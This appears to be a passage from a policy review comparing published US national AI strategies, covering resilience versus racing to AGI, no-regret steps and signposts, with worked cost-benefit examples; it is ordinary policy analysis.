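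These ten runs resemble the first step of assumption-based planning, because they show what people's choices depend on. In Two Moonshots, the load-bearing assumption was about how long a first-mover advantage would last. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly, which suggests they didn't think it could yet. The runs don't test any strategy, because the game ends with a recommendation and nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The participants were also chosen for their experience, so they are not a representative sample of future officials.

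### Strategies that promise to work in any future

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, come closest to giving officials a list of strategies to compare. They surveyed existing AI strategy documents, set out six archetypes, or simplified models, of a national strategy, and identified several no-regret steps as a foundation for any of them. They argue that existing plans focus on AI technology and neglect the wider effects of an AI revolution on national power.

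Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a single strategy. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects the winner to have an overwhelming and permanent advantage. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the ability to survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate reduced the pressure to strike first. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, "regardless of the course it takes", rather than to win the race or slow it.

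Mitre's first problem provides a way to test that claim of robustness. If AGI produced a cyberattack that destroyed a country's ability to retaliate, the country could not ride it out. Rideout therefore depends on the assumption that defenders can protect their systems as fast as attackers learn to break into them. If they can't, the strategy may still reduce the chance of war before attackers pull ahead, but it will not work in every AI future. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. This also assumes that the rival will cooperate.

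Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a fuller argument for resilience, starting from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a normal accident. When a system's parts interact in complicated ways and there is little time to react, failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects this to happen regularly as companies connect AI agents to banks, power grids and supply chains. He therefore argues that a country should aim for the greatest benefit that remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that limits the damage better than its rivals could come out ahead even if they developed advanced AI first.

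Jackson describes four futures, from one with occasional small accidents to a "firestorm" in which AI does much more harm than good. For the middle two, he gives a hypothetical example in which a runner-up gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5% lower costs from accidents and disruption, and over time overtakes the winner.

How long this takes depends on numbers that the example leaves open. Suppose that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, that the winner's yearly costs are *c*, and that the runner-up starts five years later. The runner-up's total net benefit catches up with the winner's after this many years from the winner's start:

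5 × (100 − 0.95*c*) / (0.05*c*)

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 905 |

A 5% advantage is valuable if the costs of AI nearly cancel out its benefits, and almost worthless if the costs are small. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the better futures.

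Jackson's example also assumes that the runner-up bears no costs before it adopts AI, although in his third future the damage spreads across borders. Suppose the winner's costs are 103 a year, slightly more than its benefits, and a tenth of that damage hits the runner-up during the five-year wait. The runner-up would then be worse off than the winner until about year 12, rather than ahead from the start. A country that expects such spillovers has a reason to build its defences early, which supports Jackson's advice even though it weakens his example.

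### Are the strategies shown to be robust?

The table asks the same questions about each work. "Not in summary" means that RAND's published summary of the work doesn't mention the point.

| Work | States its assumptions? | Compares options in every future? | Measures regret? | Names signposts? | Plans responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre, five problems | That AGI is plausible | No | No | No | No |
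| Pavel and colleagues, eight scenarios | Yes, for each scenario | No options | No | No | No |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, CIGI workshop | Yes, on three main variables | No, one set of responses for each scenario | No | Asks scientists to define thresholds | In outline |
| Smith and colleagues, Robot Insurgency | Players reveal theirs | No, one crisis | No | The crisis itself | Lists what players wanted to have ready |
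| Predd and colleagues, Two Moonshots | Players reveal theirs | No, one crisis | No | The crisis itself | Lists what players wanted to have ready |
| Mazarr and Agachi, six strategies | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | No-regret first steps |
| Frelinger and Mueller, AGI Rideout | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Resilience and military defences |
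| Jackson, resilience | Yes | One option, in four futures | No, but illustrates net benefit in two | No | Yes, from individuals to national government |

None of the full reports shows that a strategy is robust in RDM's sense. Jackson comes closest, because he considers how one approach would perform in four futures and explains why it matters more in some than in others. But he does not evaluate an alternative strategy, such as spending the same money on faster development, in the same futures. The claims for Rideout and for the no-regret steps are plausible, but RAND's summaries state them without testing them.

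Experts could do the missing analysis without a computer model by judging how each of the six archetypal strategies would affect each of Mitre's five problems in each of the eight scenarios, a total of 240 judgments. At five minutes each, a group could finish in 20 hours. The results would be no more reliable than the experts, but they would show which strategies fail badly on some problem in some scenario, and officials could then focus on those failures.

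### Two no-regret steps and where they cost most

A no-regret step has to be at least as good as doing without it in every future, after counting what else the same money and people could have done. This standard is hard to meet, and officials have an incentive to use the label loosely, since Fitzsimmons found that the armed services had justified favourite projects as useful in many futures.

Building AI expertise in government is one candidate for a no-regret step. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a newsletter about Mazarr's work, includes this step but does not call it no-regret, though people usually use the term for measures of this kind. Suppose a government hires 500 specialists at a total cost of $300 million a year. Even if AI stops improving, the specialists can help agencies buy and use existing systems, so the regret is small.

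Building AI expertise in government has the greatest downside when time is short and experts are scarce. If only 2,000 people in the country understand the most advanced models well enough to make them safer, hiring 500 of them could leave the companies' safety teams without the staff to prevent an accident. The Robot Insurgency participants noted that most AI talent is in the private sector and suggested partnerships with the laboratories, which would take fewer people away. There is also a political risk. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that a leader or faction could use powerful AI for its own advantage, and a government with more AI expertise could do this more effectively. They propose building checks and balances as well, so building expertise safely is a larger and harder task than hiring people.

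The other candidate is keeping a way to run essential services without AI. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators preserve manual controls and alternative communications, and the Robot Insurgency participants wanted much the same. In an invented example, an electricity company spends $40 million a year on manual controls and staff who can use them, which would prevent $2 billion of damage in a major AI failure. Over ten years this costs $400 million, so it pays for itself on average only if the chance of such a failure in that time is above 20%. In Jackson's best future, where large incidents are rare, the company would probably regret most of the $400 million.

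Jackson replies that many precautions are useful for other reasons. If the manual controls also save $10 million a year during storms and ordinary cyberattacks, the net cost falls to $300 million and the break-even chance to 15%. But some regret remains in the good future, and Jackson says that fallbacks can be inefficient and have "real costs". In a very bad future, rogue agents might also disable the backup systems. The step is best understood as insurance, which can be well worth buying even if it leaves some regret.

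A written response plan probably comes closest to the standard because it costs so little. It could still do harm if officials trusted a plan written for the wrong crisis, so they would need to rehearse it against several different attackers.

### Preparing for one decisive outcome or for any outcome

The main disagreement among these strategies is whether the arrival of AGI will by itself determine what follows. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes a common belief that the AI arms race could be over as early as 2030, then argues for restraint. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from the consultancy American Global Strategies, instead calls for urgent action to ensure that America wins. It quotes Trump's AI Action Plan, which says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

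The best argument for racing concerns AI systems that do AI research. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that the first project to automate this work could make decades of progress in a few months. A rival six months behind would then have no realistic way to catch up. If the leader also gained a decisive weapon, the rival would have to accept the leader's terms, even if it had backup generators and well-trained emergency services. A government could reasonably give up many smaller benefits to avoid this outcome, even if it thought it unlikely.

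Those who favour resilience reply that it helps without anyone having to predict when AGI will arrive or who will build it. Jackson points out that most resilience measures work even if nobody knows who caused an incident. The Robot Insurgency exercise strengthens this point, because participants couldn't agree on a response until they knew who the attacker was, while restoring the power supply would have been right whoever it was. Racing also does harm in the futures where it provokes a war or leads companies to neglect safety.

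In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also support resilience, but their argument relies on a forecast of slow effects, while Jackson's relies on not knowing which future will arrive. They expect AI to become much more capable and to transform society, but they think its effects will come at the pace that people and organisations change. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want institutions to reform. Slow adoption would give governments time to prepare for most uses of AI, but would help less against a system that spread by itself.

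In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding also argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong contest. He sees the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy instead of a sprint to AGI. Mitre lends some support to the military side of this argument, citing research suggesting that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. However, those findings come from earlier technologies, none of which could improve itself.

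Neither side has tested its strategy in the future that the other fears. Jackson sets aside futures in which the first country gains a massive and lasting advantage, while saying that they still deserve attention. The case for racing usually leaves out futures in which the winner's own systems do the damage. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted essay on American strategy, traces the disagreement to assumptions about breakthroughs. People who prioritize the most advanced models assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the reverse.

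Suppose, as an invented example, that moving $20 billion a year from AI development to resilience would prevent $50 billion of damage and lower the chance of winning the race by one percentage point. The move is worthwhile on average if winning instead of coming second is worth less than $5 trillion, because 1% of $5 trillion is $50 billion. Winning may be worth much less than that if rivals can copy a new system within a year, and far more if the lead is permanent. If spending the $20 billion on AI development also added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a war costing $20 trillion, the break-even value of winning would rise to $7 trillion, because moving the money would avoid another $20 billion in expected losses.

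Some people think the period before AGI, when nobody knows how close a rival is, could be the most dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces papers commissioned by Perry World House and RAND on whether this period or the race itself poses the greater risk. If the uncertain period is worse, a faster race might be safer because it would shorten that period. If the race is worse, countries have more to gain from restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. Tan's model of a single shared catastrophe gave less reason to hope for cooperation.

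Even if the two sides can't agree on a strategy, they could agree on a signpost, such as how many months it takes a rival to match each leading AI system. If the gap keeps shrinking, a first-mover advantage is unlikely to last, and spending on resilience looks better. If it widens after laboratories automate more of their research, the argument for racing becomes stronger. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly asks leaders to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or sceptical about AI. The gap would be hard to measure when the best systems are secret, and it could widen so quickly that a country that had waited couldn't catch up. Supporters of racing would therefore want to keep enough computing power and staff to speed up at short notice, a hedging action that supporters of resilience might accept.
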